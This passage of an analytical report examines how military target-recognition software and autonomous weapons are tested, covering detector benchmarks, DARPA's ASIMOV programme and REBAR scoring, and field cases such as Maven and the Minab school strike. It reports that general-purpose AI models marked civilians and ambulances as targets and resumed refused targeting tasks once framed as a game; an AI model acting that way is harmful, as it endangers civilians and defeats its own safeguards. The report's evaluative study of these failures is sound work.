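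The best detector scored 29.3 out of 100 for average precision, a measure that combines precision and the detection rate over all thresholds. A detection counted as correct if the area shared by the detector's box and the true box was at least half of the total area they covered. This rule caused some of the low scores, because the true box around a tank included the gun barrel and the detector's box did not. The detectors did poorly on small objects seen from the air and much better on people who appeared large in the image. Liezenga and colleagues conclude that developers still need military training images.

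The low score is poor evidence of how well the detectors distinguish military targets from civilians, and a high score would be no better. A detector that boxed every tank and every family car and labelled them all "vehicle" would score 100. One that reported all the tanks and ignored the cars would lose points for each car it left out. The scoring therefore penalises the behaviour that would protect civilians if a weapon attacked whatever the software reported. The team acknowledges that an operator would still have to judge the threat from each vehicle or person, and did not intend the detectors for operational use.

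Datasets can label civilian vehicles separately from military ones. *AutoDetect* (2025), a study of attacks on military detection software, assembled 1,456 images labelled as civilian cars, military trucks or military tanks. With these labels, testers can count how often software calls a civilian car a tank. But there is no class for civilian trucks, so software could score perfectly by telling cars, trucks and tanks apart and still label a civilian truck as military.

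### Radar operators and a decoy truck

People who search radar images for targets can also mistake one vehicle for another. *Effects of TEL Confusers on Operator Target Acquisition Performance with SAR Imagery* (See, Schneider and Kuperman, 1998) reports an experiment in which ten operators looked for a Scud missile launcher in simulated radar images. Each operator viewed 312 different images five times each, for a total of 1,560 viewings. The operators decided whether the launcher was present, rated their confidence, and marked its position if they thought they had found it. Unlike a closed-set classifier, they could always answer that there was no target.

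The confuser was the M-548, a U.S. Army tracked cargo carrier, and up to three appeared beside the launcher. The clutter consisted of 15, 45 or 135 trees per image. The researchers placed every vehicle in the open, so the trees never hid one.

Overall, the operators detected the launcher 93% of the time and reported one in 4% of the images without it. They were slower, less confident and worse at telling launcher images from the rest in the images with the most trees than in those with the fewest. The number of confusers had no significant overall effect on confidence, correct detections, false alarms, the ability to tell the images apart or the willingness to report a target. It affected only speed. Operators took about 0.3 seconds longer when there were two or more confusers, perhaps just because they had more objects to look at.

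The M-548 was a poor confuser, so these results don't show that confusers can't fool human operators. The M-548 is about 6 metres long, while the launcher is about 13, and the machine gun on the M-548's cab left a distinctive tail in the radar image. The operators had also studied pictures of both vehicles from every angle in the test. When a launcher was present and they reported one, they mistakenly marked the M-548 only 0.5% of the time. They did worse when the launcher faced directly towards or away from the radar, which made the difference in length harder to see. See and colleagues recommended repeating the experiment with the M-520, a wheeled truck nearly 10 metres long.

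Their report also describes an experiment in which tank gunners confused similar vehicles more often. O'Kane and colleagues (1997) showed 18 gunners thermal images of 15 Russian and American military vehicles. When the gunners named a specific vehicle, they were wrong 45% of the time. The researchers had rated how much each pair of vehicles differed in features such as wheels, tracks and guns, on a scale from 1 to 9. A quarter of the mix-ups were between pairs rated 1, and fewer than 5% were between pairs rated 9.

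The result of a test with confusers therefore depends on which confusers the testers choose, whether they are testing people or software. Testers who want a good result can use vehicles that look nothing like the target. Neither experiment included civilian vehicles, so they did not measure how often an operator would confuse an army lorry with a civilian one of the same make.

### Cases that no object label settles

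Better labels and better rejection would help with the bus and the grocer's lorry, because their appearance is usually enough to identify them. These improvements would help less when the lawfulness of an attack depends on the people involved.

Three fighters might ride to an attack in an ordinary pickup, with their rifles on the floor, while a farmer drives another pickup in the next lane. "Pickup" is the correct label for both vehicles. If pickups are on the target list, the weapon may attack the farmer. If they are not, good open-set software rejects both vehicles, which protects the farmer but lets the fighters through. A label for pickups with mounted machine guns would be useful, but it would not apply to the fighters' pickup, which has no mounted gun.

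An armed civilian can be hard to distinguish from a fighter because a visible weapon doesn't show the person's role. A shopkeeper guarding his door at night and a fighter waiting in the next doorway may both be men in ordinary clothes with rifles. To tell them apart, an observer might need to watch what they do for some time, know who lives in the street, or hear from someone who does.

A soldier who surrenders is no longer a lawful target, but his uniform and body heat are the same as before. Software could usefully learn to recognise raised hands, but a person may also surrender by waving a cloth or calling out, and a wounded man may be unable to lift his arms.

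*Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) describes a similar change during an imagined mission in a town. An AI assistant tracks an enemy armoured vehicle and predicts where it would be a valid target without harm to civilians or protected buildings. The assistant also reports movement around the vehicle, and a drone detects wounded soldiers. The label "enemy armoured vehicle" is still correct, but the operator now has to consider people whom the law may protect.

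To test software on such cases, testers would need a record of who each person was, what that person was doing, and when an attack became lawful or stopped being lawful, in addition to the usual list of objects in the scene. Military lawyers might disagree about the right entry for some scenes.

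## Simulated missions with civilian bystanders

In a simulated town, testers assign every character's role, so they know who is a fighter and who is a civilian. They can put a fighter in one doorway and a shopkeeper in the next, fly a virtual drone past, and compare its decisions with the assigned roles. Then they can move the shopkeeper ten metres closer and run the scene again with everything else unchanged. Nobody could do this with a live weapon and real people, and it would be slow even with an unarmed drone and hired actors.

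Speed matters because testers need thousands of independent cases to establish a very low error rate. In *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025), Akay, Tolley and Abbass add that AI systems face far more possible situations than people could examine one by one, so computers have to generate and score most of the tests.

Hans, Ustun and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards AI-Assisted Generation of Military Training Scenarios* that realistic virtual exercises, like live ones, are expensive and need specialists to build them, which limits their number and variety. To address this, they have language models draft the scenarios, as do some developers of tests for autonomous systems.

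Including bystanders in a simulation is useful only if the scoring covers what happens to them. *Zero-Shot Mission-Level Evaluation for Aerial MLLM Agents* (2026) scores simulated drone missions on progress, success, collisions and efficiency. None of these measures would register danger to a bystander unless the drone hit that person. This is reasonable for unarmed drones, but military simulations have had a similar gap. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a study of language models making decisions in simulated conflicts, found no earlier simulation of this kind that assessed targeting for legal and moral risk.

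### DARPA's ASIMOV programme

DARPA is funding simulated tests for autonomous weapons through a programme called ASIMOV. In its call for proposals, *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024), DARPA asks for ways to measure how ethically difficult a scenario is and how ready an autonomous system is to perform in it. The approach is modelled on the technology readiness levels that engineers have used since the 1970s to describe how mature an invention is. ASIMOV does not develop weapons or the software that controls them. DARPA chose autonomous weapons as the test case because it considers them the most demanding.

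The call sets out two year-long phases, with numerical targets for the tests themselves. "Coverage" is the share of scenarios that a test can score correctly or without an error, and it should rise from 80% in the first phase to 95% in the second. "Repeatability" is the share of trials in which the test returns the correct readiness level despite small changes to the scenario, and it should rise from 68% to 95%. Both requirements are sensible, but a test could meet them in a simulator and still predict poorly how a weapon behaves outside one.

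In December 2024, DARPA (2024) named the seven contractors: CoVar, Kitware, Lockheed Martin, RTX Technology Research Center, Saab, Systems & Technology Research, and the University of New South Wales (UNSW) in Australia. CoVar's contract is worth $8 million, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy* (2024), and Kitware (2024) reported that its own is worth $3.9 million. UNSW works with an American partner on a project titled "Adversarial Generative Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems", according to Arizona State University's *ASU researchers awarded DARPA contract to develop framework for measuring ethical readiness* (2025).

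The seven contractors include major weapons manufacturers such as Lockheed Martin and RTX. A philosopher from a rejected team told The New Republic that paying RTX to work out the ethics of AI weapons sounded like a satirical headline. Peter Asaro, a philosopher who campaigns for arms control on robots, told the magazine that ethics "isn't quantitative". His objection is stronger against a single score for how ethical a weapon is than against a count of how often a drone marks a target beside a bystander, which anyone can check once the testers have defined "beside". T. J. Klausutis, who manages the programme for DARPA, said when the contracts were announced, "We don’t know if what we’re trying to do is even possible".

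DARPA also promised to make the work public and said it intended to open the tools to everyone. Its programme page, DARPA's *ASIMOV*, still lists aims but no results. Teams that include ASIMOV contractors have published at least three related papers, which credit DARPA or the Department of Defense for funding but don't name the programme. Only one tests a military drone among civilians.

The UNSW paper by Akay and colleagues is about combining several ethical measures into one score. In its example, one kind of mission averages 15 on force protection and 4 on proportionality, while a second kind averages 8 and 10. With weights of 54% for force protection and 46% for proportionality, calculated from how much each measure varied, the first kind scores higher, 9.94 to 8.92. When the calculation also uses an expert's prior judgement, the weights become 7% and 93%, and the second kind scores higher,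 9.86 to 4.77. The choice of weights therefore determines which kind of mission the weapon appears better suited to.

Akay and colleagues would give casualties less weight if they were high in every scenario. They argue that a measure that barely varies does not help anyone choose between options. This part of their reasoning for the weights is hard to accept, because a weapon that killed many people in every scenario could then receive only a small penalty for those deaths. The paper's example has no known civilians in the area and uses 1,200 random samples instead of a simulator.

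*SEED-SET* (Parashar, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper from MIT and Saab, presents software for choosing test scenarios when only a limited number can be run. The software learns from earlier runs and picks new scenarios that are informative or likely to matter to the people affected, with a language model standing in for those people. The researchers tried it on power grids, traffic routes and a fire-fighting drone that decides whether to spray chemicals near homes, a museum and a gas station. It generated up to twice as many of the desired test cases as the methods they compared it with. This kind of search is good for finding failures, but the failure rate in cases chosen for their difficulty does not estimate the rate in ordinary use.

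### How REBAR builds a test

The third paper (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, May 2026) describes REBAR, the Reference Ethical Benchmark for Autonomy Readiness. The team includes researchers from Kitware and several of the partners Kitware named when it announced its ASIMOV contract.

The team starts from the Department of Defense's five principles for AI, which require it to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. No simulator can measure "responsible" directly, so the team breaks each principle into testable attributes, the attributes into behaviours, and the behaviours into "observables" that software can read from a simulation's records. For example, object detection is an attribute, detecting the objects that matter to the task is a behaviour under it, and detecting one specific vehicle is an observable. The published version has 43 attributes, 121 behaviours and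 135 observables.

A user describes a mission and a scene in ordinary English, such as a scene with one or two vehicles 20 to 40 metres away. A language model converts the description into a specification for the simulator, and other software can generate tens of thousands of variations of it. These can change the weather, the quality of the satellite navigation signal or the number of bystanders. Before each run, a solver places the objects and checks that they meet the specified distances and don't overlap.

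That check would not show whether the scene matched the user's description. If the user wrote "a family sheltering behind the truck" and the language model placed the family in front of it, the simulator would run the wrong scene without reporting an error. *AutonomyLens* (2026), a proposal for testing autonomous systems in simulation, treats all language model output as a draft that needs validation and review, a precaution that would also suit REBAR.

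The simulator is Falcon, a commercial product that renders realistic scenes. The drone's software flies the mission using simulated camera images, and the system records what the software detected and decided. Testers can also bypass the camera and give the software a perfect list of objects, or a deliberately degraded one. If the drone still makes a bad decision with the perfect list, they know its vision did not cause the error.

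### Difficulty and scoring

Each observable gets a difficulty between 0 and 100 that depends on the scene, not on the drone. Diller and colleagues give the example of identifying vehicles from the air, for which they rate the time of day, altitude, fog and rain separately. For a drone flying at 3,000 metres, five hours from solar noon, with rain at level 1 and fog at level 2, the time of day rates about 66, the altitude about 51, the fog 30 and the rain 20. The observable's difficulty is the lowest of these ratings, 20.

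The drone passes or fails each observable. It passes vehicle detection if it detects the vehicle in at least half of the camera frames that show it, counting only detections in which the software's confidence is above 0.35. If it passes, its score is the observable's difficulty, with a small adjustment of at most 4 points for how far it beat the threshold. If it fails, it earns no score.

An attribute's score for a run is the lowest score among the observables the drone passed. Its "confidence" is the share of observables the drone passed, so a confidence of 83% does not mean that the score has an 83% chance of being right. The paper works through two runs with three observables, here called A, B and C.

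| | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A (difficulty 30) | Pass | Fail |
| B (difficulty 80) | Pass | Pass |
| C (difficulty 50) | Pass | Pass |
| Score | 30 | 50 |
| Confidence | 100% | 67% |

In the first run, the lowest score is 30. In the second, the drone fails A, the easiest item, so the 30 drops out and the lowest remaining score is 50. The final result averages the two runs, giving a score of 40 with 83% confidence.

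Doing worse in the second run raised the drone's score. A drone that failed A every time would finish with a score of 50 and 67% confidence, while one that passed everything would finish with a score of 30 and 100% confidence. A buyer who compared only the scores would pick the drone that fails the easy task. Confidence alone is just as misleading, because a drone can reach 100% by passing only trivial tasks. Diller and colleagues chose this method because it tracks successes and failures separately, so they intend people to read the two numbers together.

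Even the pair of numbers doesn't show which item the drone failed. It would be 40 and 83% whether A were "does not mark a target beside a bystander" or "spots the truck". The problem grows at higher levels of the hierarchy. If each of the 135 observables counted equally, a drone that always endangered bystanders but passed everything else could have an overall confidence of 99%.

The paper's general formula for confidence could give a score that doesn't reflect the failure. It calculates the share of nodes directly below an attribute that have a score. Both behaviours still have one in the second run, so the formula gives 100%. The worked example counts observables instead and gets 67%, which is more sensible.

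### The drone that marked targets beside bystanders

Diller and colleagues tried REBAR on a simple drone program they had written. The simulated quadcopter looks for military assets such as a mobile radar. It flies to the area where intelligence places the target, searches in parallel strips, and then identifies or engages the target once certain conditions are met. The researchers generated 215 configurations, varying the direction of approach, how well the target was concealed, and the density and proximity of civilians.

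Diller and colleagues report on five of the 43 attributes. The drone did well at classifying civilian people and vehicles, classifying enemy ones, detecting objects in general and accomplishing its mission. It did badly on the fifth attribute, which required it to avoid marking targets near bystanders. The confidence score for this attribute was low even in configurations rated low in difficulty, though they give no figure. They conclude that the drone should not be deployed where civilian bystanders are likely.

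This drone would have looked ready for use if testers had measured only mission success. That measure can also give a more dangerous drone a higher score than a safer one. For example, if people were standing beside the radar in 40 of 100 missions, a drone that marked the radar every time would succeed in all 100, while a drone that held off whenever people were too close would succeed in 60.

A recognition test would also have missed the problem, even with many civilians in the scene. The drone could generally tell bystanders from military targets, but it still marked a target with bystanders next to it. This is probably because the engagement conditions listed in the paper concern whether the object is the right one, not who is standing nearby. The conditions are a sufficiently confident detection, several observations from different viewpoints and the same label in consecutive frames.

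The experiment is therefore good evidence that REBAR can detect a missing safeguard, but it provides little evidence about how autonomous weapons behave in general. A drone with an explicit rule about bystanders might do much better. Testing one would also have been a useful check on REBAR, because the drone's score on the fifth attribute should be higher.

Requiring a drone to hold back near bystanders is also stricter than the law. The rule of proportionality allows some attacks that are expected to harm civilians, and marking a target is not yet an attack if a person reviews it. A drone that never marked anything would score perfectly on this attribute, so testers have to consider that score alongside mission success.

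Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026) found similar behaviour in general-purpose AI models. Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, built a virtual battlefield with soldiers, civilians, journalists and medics, and asked the models to mark targets in drone images. The models often marked civilians, ambulances and surrendering soldiers. Vals AI did not set out to measure targeting accuracy, so the results show that these errors occur but not how often a working weapon would make them.

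### Weaknesses in the experiment

Diller and colleagues set difficulty by the easiest factor so that a success gets no more credit than the easiest part of the scene justifies. But this rule makes failures confusing. On their scale for vehicle detection, a flight at solar noon gets a difficulty of 10, the lowest rating, even from 6,000 metres in the heaviest rain and thickest fog. A drone that failed in those conditions would appear to have failed an easy test.

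The same may apply to the main result. A low rating on the bystander attribute means that at least one factor was easy, so the scene could still have been crowded. The paper does not include the difficulty scale for that attribute. The advice against using the drone around civilians is still sound because the drone often failed in scenes with them, but the ratings do not show that it failed when everything about the scene was easy.

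The three settings for civilian density are 313.3, 390.1 and 453.3, and those for proximity are 229.9, 259.1 and 362.4. No units are given, so a reader cannot tell whether the nearest civilian was across the street or at the other end of the village. The highest density is only about 1.4 times the lowest, and none is zero, so the listed settings include no run without civilians to serve as a control. They also allow only 72 combinations, which leaves the rest of the 215 configurations unexplained.

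The results also depend on thresholds that the testers choose. A drone that detects a vehicle in 55% of frames passes if the threshold is 50% but fails if it is 60%. For bystanders, testers must choose what distance counts as "near", and a manufacturer that chose a short one could turn many failures into passes without changing the drone. Having someone other than the manufacturer set the thresholds before the test would remove much of this temptation.

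Even if all 215 runs had succeeded, the true failure rate could still have been about 1.4% by the rule of three, which assumes independent runs. Simulators can easily produce more runs, but ten thousand scenes built from the same few digital pedestrians would not be independent, much like repeated passes over the same few vehicles.

Diller and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Breaking principles down into observables and writing the software that reads the simulation's records both take a great deal of work by people who understand robotics and the military task. They think generative AI could automate some of this work, but consider it hard to keep the output factually accurate. Simulation also cannot measure some properties, such as whether a physical kill switch works or whether the hardware withstands tampering, so it cannot fully test the "governable" principle, which requires that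 people be able to shut down a misbehaving system.

### Simulated and real sensors

DARPA concedes in its call that synthetic data cannot fully reproduce what real sensors record. It argues that this matters less for ASIMOV, which is meant to measure how weapons reason about ethically complex situations rather than how well they recognise objects.

Failures in simulation are better evidence about combat than successes are. If a drone has correctly identified a bystander and marks the target beside her anyway, a more realistic camera image would not help. But suppose engineers add a rule against marking targets near people, and the drone then obeys it in every simulated run. The rule works only when the drone detects the person. If the real camera misses one lone bystander in five because of shade or an awning, the drone will follow the rule and still mark the target in a fifth of the cases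 where a lone bystander is nearby.

Radar research suggests how large the difference between simulated and real data can be. In the confuser experiment by Flynn and colleagues, adding a few real images to the simulated training data doubled the share of real targets that single networks identified correctly. This evidence is indirect because the software was trained in simulation, not tested there. Still, it is a strong reason not to assume that a recognition rate measured in a simulator will hold in the field.

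CoVar's team uses Falcon too, according to Military Embedded Systems, so if Falcon's simulated people are unusually easy to detect, two of the seven ASIMOV projects could overrate the same drones.

Vals AI found that general-purpose AI models that refused a task, or stopped after seeing casualties, usually continued once the task was presented as a game. A weapon that used such a model might behave differently in a simulator than in a real village because the simulator looks like a game. Better graphics would only partly reduce this problem if the instructions still revealed that it was a simulation.

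In the second phase of ASIMOV, DARPA planned for government testers to collect field data and for contractors to calibrate their simulators against it. REBAR's published results don't include a comparison between simulator and field data. A direct comparison would require the same drone to fly the same mission over the same layout in Falcon and on a range, with mannequins or volunteers as bystanders and no live weapon. Testers could then compare the results for each observable. Agreement on vehicle detection would not be enough, because a simulator that is accurate for vehicles may be inaccurate for people.

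## Results from field trials and combat

Field trials use real sensors in real weather, and combat also involves real civilians, so both are closer to actual use than simulation is. Their results are harder to interpret because a failure outside the laboratory can have several causes. The software may never have had to reject civilians as targets in a test. The season, sensor or viewing angle may have changed since its training. The intelligence behind an attack may have been wrong before any software processed an image, or a person may have made the mistake. Only the first of these causes is directly relevant to the criticism of clean scenarios, and few documented cases clearly show it.

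### An Air Force recogniser with misplaced confidence

In 2021 Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence official, described a test of an experimental target recogniser. According to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the software did well with data from a sensor that looked at an angle for a single surface-to-surface missile. It then received data from a different sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson said the software was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", but its confidence in its answers was 90%.

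If confidence figures are accurate, nine out of ten reports made with 90% confidence should be correct. If this software made 100 reports under the new conditions, each with 90% confidence, about 75 would be wrong. An operator who had set it to hide reports below 80% confidence would still see all 75 wrong reports.

The cause in this case was a change in conditions. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the test can't show which mattered most, although laboratory experiments have found large drops in performance from a change of angle alone. Simpson's account includes no civilians or civilian vehicles. He blamed the training data, not the algorithm, and the usual remedy is to collect more varied data. This is harder for an air force than for a maker of driverless cars, because Russian and Chinese missiles are much harder to photograph from every side than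 pedestrians are.

Simpson did not say how many images were used or how accurate the software was under the original conditions, so the 25% figure is an anecdote that nobody can check. It is fairly credible, though, since he had little reason to make his own service's software look bad.

### Analysts who check the software's reports

Col. Joe O'Callaghan, who led AI-enabled targeting for the U.S. Army's 18th Airborne Corps, gave more encouraging figures in October 2021 while discussing Scarlet Dragon, a bombing exercise that relied on satellite images. In a recent test, he said, the software alone scored 44%, human analysts alone about 85%, and analysts who checked the places the software flagged more than 95%. The work took about an hour instead of more than five because nobody had to search all 700 square kilometres of imagery, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In DOD Experiments,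 Target Identification Gets Faster, More Accurate With AI*.

The magazine calls the first two figures "precision", while O'Callaghan spoke more loosely of the ability to identify what to look for. The combined result makes more sense if each figure is the share of reports that were correct. Of every 100 places the software flagged, 44 would then have held a target. If the analysts kept all 44 and wrongly accepted only 2 of the other 56, more than 95% of their reports would have been correct. If the software had instead found only 44% of the targets, analysts who looked only at the places it flagged could not have found more than 44% either.

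On this reading, the analysts were very good at removing false alarms, but the figures exclude targets the software never flagged. They also don't show how many of the false alarms were civilian vehicles, or how many of those the analysts caught. The test provides stronger evidence for a remedy than for any particular explanation of the failures.

The remedy works only if people really check. Kraus (2026), reviewing a book by the journalist Katrina Manson in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, mentions an officer who described rapidly agreeing with the software: "Accept. Accept. Accept." A person working at that speed may add little to the software's precision. In *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, Oliverio (2026) reported that witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control.

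### Project Maven's accuracy

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to find people, vehicles and other objects in drone video. The name now covers a family of recognition programs. The Maven Smart System, built mainly by Palantir, shows the objects they detect on a map with other intelligence and helps staff choose a weapon for each target.

Several accuracy figures for Maven are public, mostly through secondhand reports. *Operationalizing Project Maven*, in Trajectory Magazine, repeats an early figure from the news site Defense One. *NYT* (York, 2024), a Kyiv Independent article, repeats Bloomberg's later figures on tanks.

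| Setting | Reported result | Account |
|---|---|---|
| A week after combat trials began | About 80% accuracy on people, vehicles and types of building | Trajectory Magazine |
| Early use in Somalia | More than half of detections wrong | Kraus |
| Tanks, various kinds of imagery | Software about 60%, soldiers 84% | York |
| Tanks in snow | Software 30% | York |

The first two results could both be true, although they seem to conflict. Suppose a drone films 100 real objects, and the software labels 80 correctly and misses the other 20. If it also marks 100 bushes and shadows as people or vehicles, only 80 of its 180 reports, or 44%, are right. A developer could report 80% accuracy even though most of the detections an operator would see are false alarms.

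Kraus writes that the software's early users, special operations troops in Somalia, found it useless and disconnected it, but that it sometimes proved useful later, with help from a contractor. In one live raid it picked out a person hiding in the bushes whom every human screener had missed, which shows that software with many false alarms can still make a valuable find.

The snow figure is the clearest field evidence that surroundings affect recognition. Snow can cover part of a tank and also changes the ground around it, and either may have caused the software's loss of accuracy. York gives no figure for soldiers in snow. If their accuracy also fell, some of the software's loss came from images that were hard for anyone to read. York also gives no separate figures for towns, forest and open country. In its introduction to an interview with Manson, GZERO Media (2026) reports more generally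 that algorithms trained in one environment fail in another.

All this is evidence that changed conditions were a cause. None of the figures separates false alarms on civilian vehicles from other mistakes, so they don't show how often Maven would label a tractor as a tank.

The results from the 2023 and 2024 exercises are also old. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that the system has improved dramatically since those exercises, in which the 18th Airborne Corps used about 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. CSIS also writes that the system can speed up decisions without sacrificing the quality of judgement. That may be right, but no published measurement supports it, because the gains CSIS documents are in speed and staffing and it reports no current error rate.

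### Drones under jamming in Alaska

In June 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for adopting commercial technology, tested long-range attack drones from two American companies near Fairbanks, Alaska. The drones had to find, track and hit a target while their navigation and radio signals were being jammed. *Jammed and confused* (Albon, 2025) describes the four days of flights.

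On the second day, the Red Dragon drone from the company AV repeatedly failed to find its target under jamming and crashed into a hill. The Sender drone from the company Dragoon flew past its target, hit the ground and caught fire. Both drones came closer to their targets by the end of the trial, but neither did well against jamming. Trent Emeneker, who ran the project, said it was too early to tell how much jamming or software bugs were to blame. Albon gives no hit rates.

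The range was a sparse stretch of dirt, so civilian traffic can't explain the failures. Jamming changes the conditions without changing how a scene looks. The trial was still useful as a first-stage test because it exposed serious problems early, but it provides no evidence about whether either drone could tell a military lorry from a civilian one.

The crashes also show a danger that recognition tests don't measure. A drone that loses its target over a town must still come down somewhere, and it may harm people even if its software never misidentified them as a target.

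Two Ukrainian companies in the same project were absent from Alaska because they were flying their drones in the war at home. According to Emeneker, one had already met its contractual test requirements, but no error rate has been published.

### Self-guided drones in Ukraine and Libya

Drones that lock on to a target by computer vision are a response to the jamming that defeated the aircraft in Alaska. An operator can choose the target and let the drone finish the attack after the radio link fails, which makes the drone semi-autonomous under the American definition.

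The people who report on their performance have different interests and measure different things. According to York, an unnamed source told CNN in April 2024 that AI let Ukraine's long-range drones hit within metres of their targets despite jamming. The source was describing attacks on Russian oil refineries and similar sites. A refinery is large and stationary, and planners set the route in advance, so even if the claim is accurate, it shows that the drones can navigate but not that they can pick out a tank on a busy road.

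American officers have published figures on how many possible targets the 18th Airborne Corps passed to Ukraine using Maven after May 2022. The corps sometimes passed 70 in a day, and once 267, according to Kraus. These figures don't measure how many of those targets were correct.

A hit rate measures the share of drones that strike what they aim at, so it would not settle the question either. It falls when a battery fails or the wind picks up. A drone that locks on to a civilian van and destroys it counts as a hit unless somebody identifies the van afterwards.

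In a famous case from Libya, a United Nations report said that Kargu-2 drones, made by the Turkish company STM, may have autonomously attacked forces loyal to the warlord Khalifa Haftar in 2020. Federico Borsari of the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) notes that the UN experts could provide no evidence that the drones had operated autonomously. STM, which has an interest in denying it, said that a human operator has to approve each attack, and an engineer who worked on the drone told Borsari the same. Nobody has established whether the drones chose their own targets or, if they did, how often they chose correctly.

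Borsari wrote soon after the UN General Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023, so his analysis is too old to describe the drones of 2026. He found that armed forces usually used weapons with limited autonomy only against specific targets in uncluttered places. If they still do, a good combat record could result from careful use as much as from accurate target recognition, and it would not show that the weapons would perform as well in a town.

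### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, argues that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little clutter, but not in close combat on the ground, where a street can be full of rubble, burned-out vehicles and unpredictable civilians. The contrast is broadly right, but an open sky can also be full of things that a weapon must not shoot.

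On March 23, 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. A British board of inquiry found that the Patriot had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Patriot's criteria for such missiles were broad because they covered types from around the world, not just those Iraq might have. The Tornado's electronic identification system was not working. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and they had trained to trust the Patriot system. On April 2, another Patriot shot down a U.S. Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

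The Iraqi air force did not fly, so almost everything in the air was friendly apart from a small number of missiles, and there were many chances for a false alarm. Civilians pose a similar problem, though none were involved here. In the Tornado case, the evidence supports a mixture of causes: classification rules that did not fit the theatre, a failed identification system and a crew that trusted the machine too much.

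### A correct detection near Barisha

In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Barisha, Syria. Maven's software detected a vehicle nearby that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. A passenger named Barakat lost an arm, and two of his friends died. He later told the American broadcaster NPR that they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. Shabibi (2026) retells the case in *Maven's dawn* for Airwars, a group that records civilian harm, and credits Manson's book with revealing Maven's role.

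The U.S. military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review. If his account is true, the software correctly identified a vehicle, but a commander mistakenly treated the people inside as a threat during a raid.

The case therefore supports human error, and it also shows how a correct detection can endanger civilians simply by drawing attention to them.

### The school in Minab

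On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, an American strike hit a primary school in the city of Minab. The French technology site Developpez cites a Bloomberg report that 123 children died. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a United Nations mission put the total death toll at 157 and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

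The American armed forces used Maven on a very large scale. CSIS writes that it helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, states that it supported almost all of 13,500 strikes in Iran. Maven's involvement in a mistaken strike therefore does not by itself suggest that Maven caused the mistake.

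According to Bloomberg's account of the Pentagon investigation, faulty intelligence, outdated images and excessive use of Maven contributed to the strike. The headline of the Developpez article relaying that account, *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine*, goes further and presents Palantir's AI as the origin of the strike. EconoTimes says Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) adds ignored warnings to the list of causes.

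Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Retired Gen. David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. Both statements could be true even if that person relied too heavily on the software.

The inquiry began in March and included interviews with service members involved in the strike, The Jerusalem Post reported in *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. The article also cites a CNN report that the military delayed a related intelligence review. Newsweek reported that the Pentagon had not released the inquiry's findings by November 26. Until it releases them, outsiders cannot check how much the data, the software and the staff were each to blame.

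The evidence so far points to bad intelligence and human error at Minab. A recogniser fails in clutter when it mislabels what its sensor currently shows. If the image is old, however, software and staff can label everything in it correctly and still send a missile to a building full of children. Adding civilian vehicles to a recognition test would not have revealed that weakness.

To check whether old information would lead to a mistaken attack, testers could put an outdated entry into a practice target list, supply a recent image that contradicts it, and record whether the software flags the conflict or staff notice it before they approve an attack. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022) proposed software that could help detect such conflicts. It would compare the images behind an earlier estimate of civilian harm with newer ones and alert staff to differences,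 such as extra vehicles beside a building.

### How often people misidentify civilians

How much a recogniser's mistakes matter depends partly on the mistakes people make without it. Lewis and Ilachinski work for CNA, an American research organisation that has analysed about 2,000 incidents of civilian harm. CNA found that in about half of the incidents, the attacking forces had mistaken civilians for the target. In Afghanistan, the U.S. military had assumed that civilian harm usually happened when an attack on a real target also hit people nearby.

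The figure of one half is a share of harmful incidents, not of all attacks. It excludes every occasion when soldiers saw civilians and correctly left them alone, so it can't be compared with a recogniser's false-alarm rate. It does show that misidentification can still happen with a person in control.

Many of these errors came from misunderstandings and had little to do with eyesight. In Iraq, drivers approaching checkpoints often failed to notice soldiers waving at them through the dust, and soldiers took their failure to stop as a sign of attack. Some soldiers pointed green lasers at cars as a warning, which drivers took as a signal to go. Even with a clearer view of the cars, the soldiers would not have known what the drivers had understood. American forces caused more than 500 civilian casualties at checkpoints and during convoy operations in the first half of 2005.

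In other incidents, surveillance crews lost track of the right vehicle and followed a civilian one instead. In others, civilians walked into view after the operator had zoomed in on the target, when it was too late to stop the weapon. Lewis and Ilachinski suggest that software could detect both problems. A recogniser could therefore reduce civilian harm even if it weren't allowed to choose targets.

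Ramos describes how several sources can support the same mistake. In August 2009 he was leading a platoon of U.S. Army Rangers through a long firefight in Afghanistan. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, but they hit the wrong location and wounded two Rangers. The victims were soldiers, but observers could also agree on a mistake that leads to an attack on civilians.

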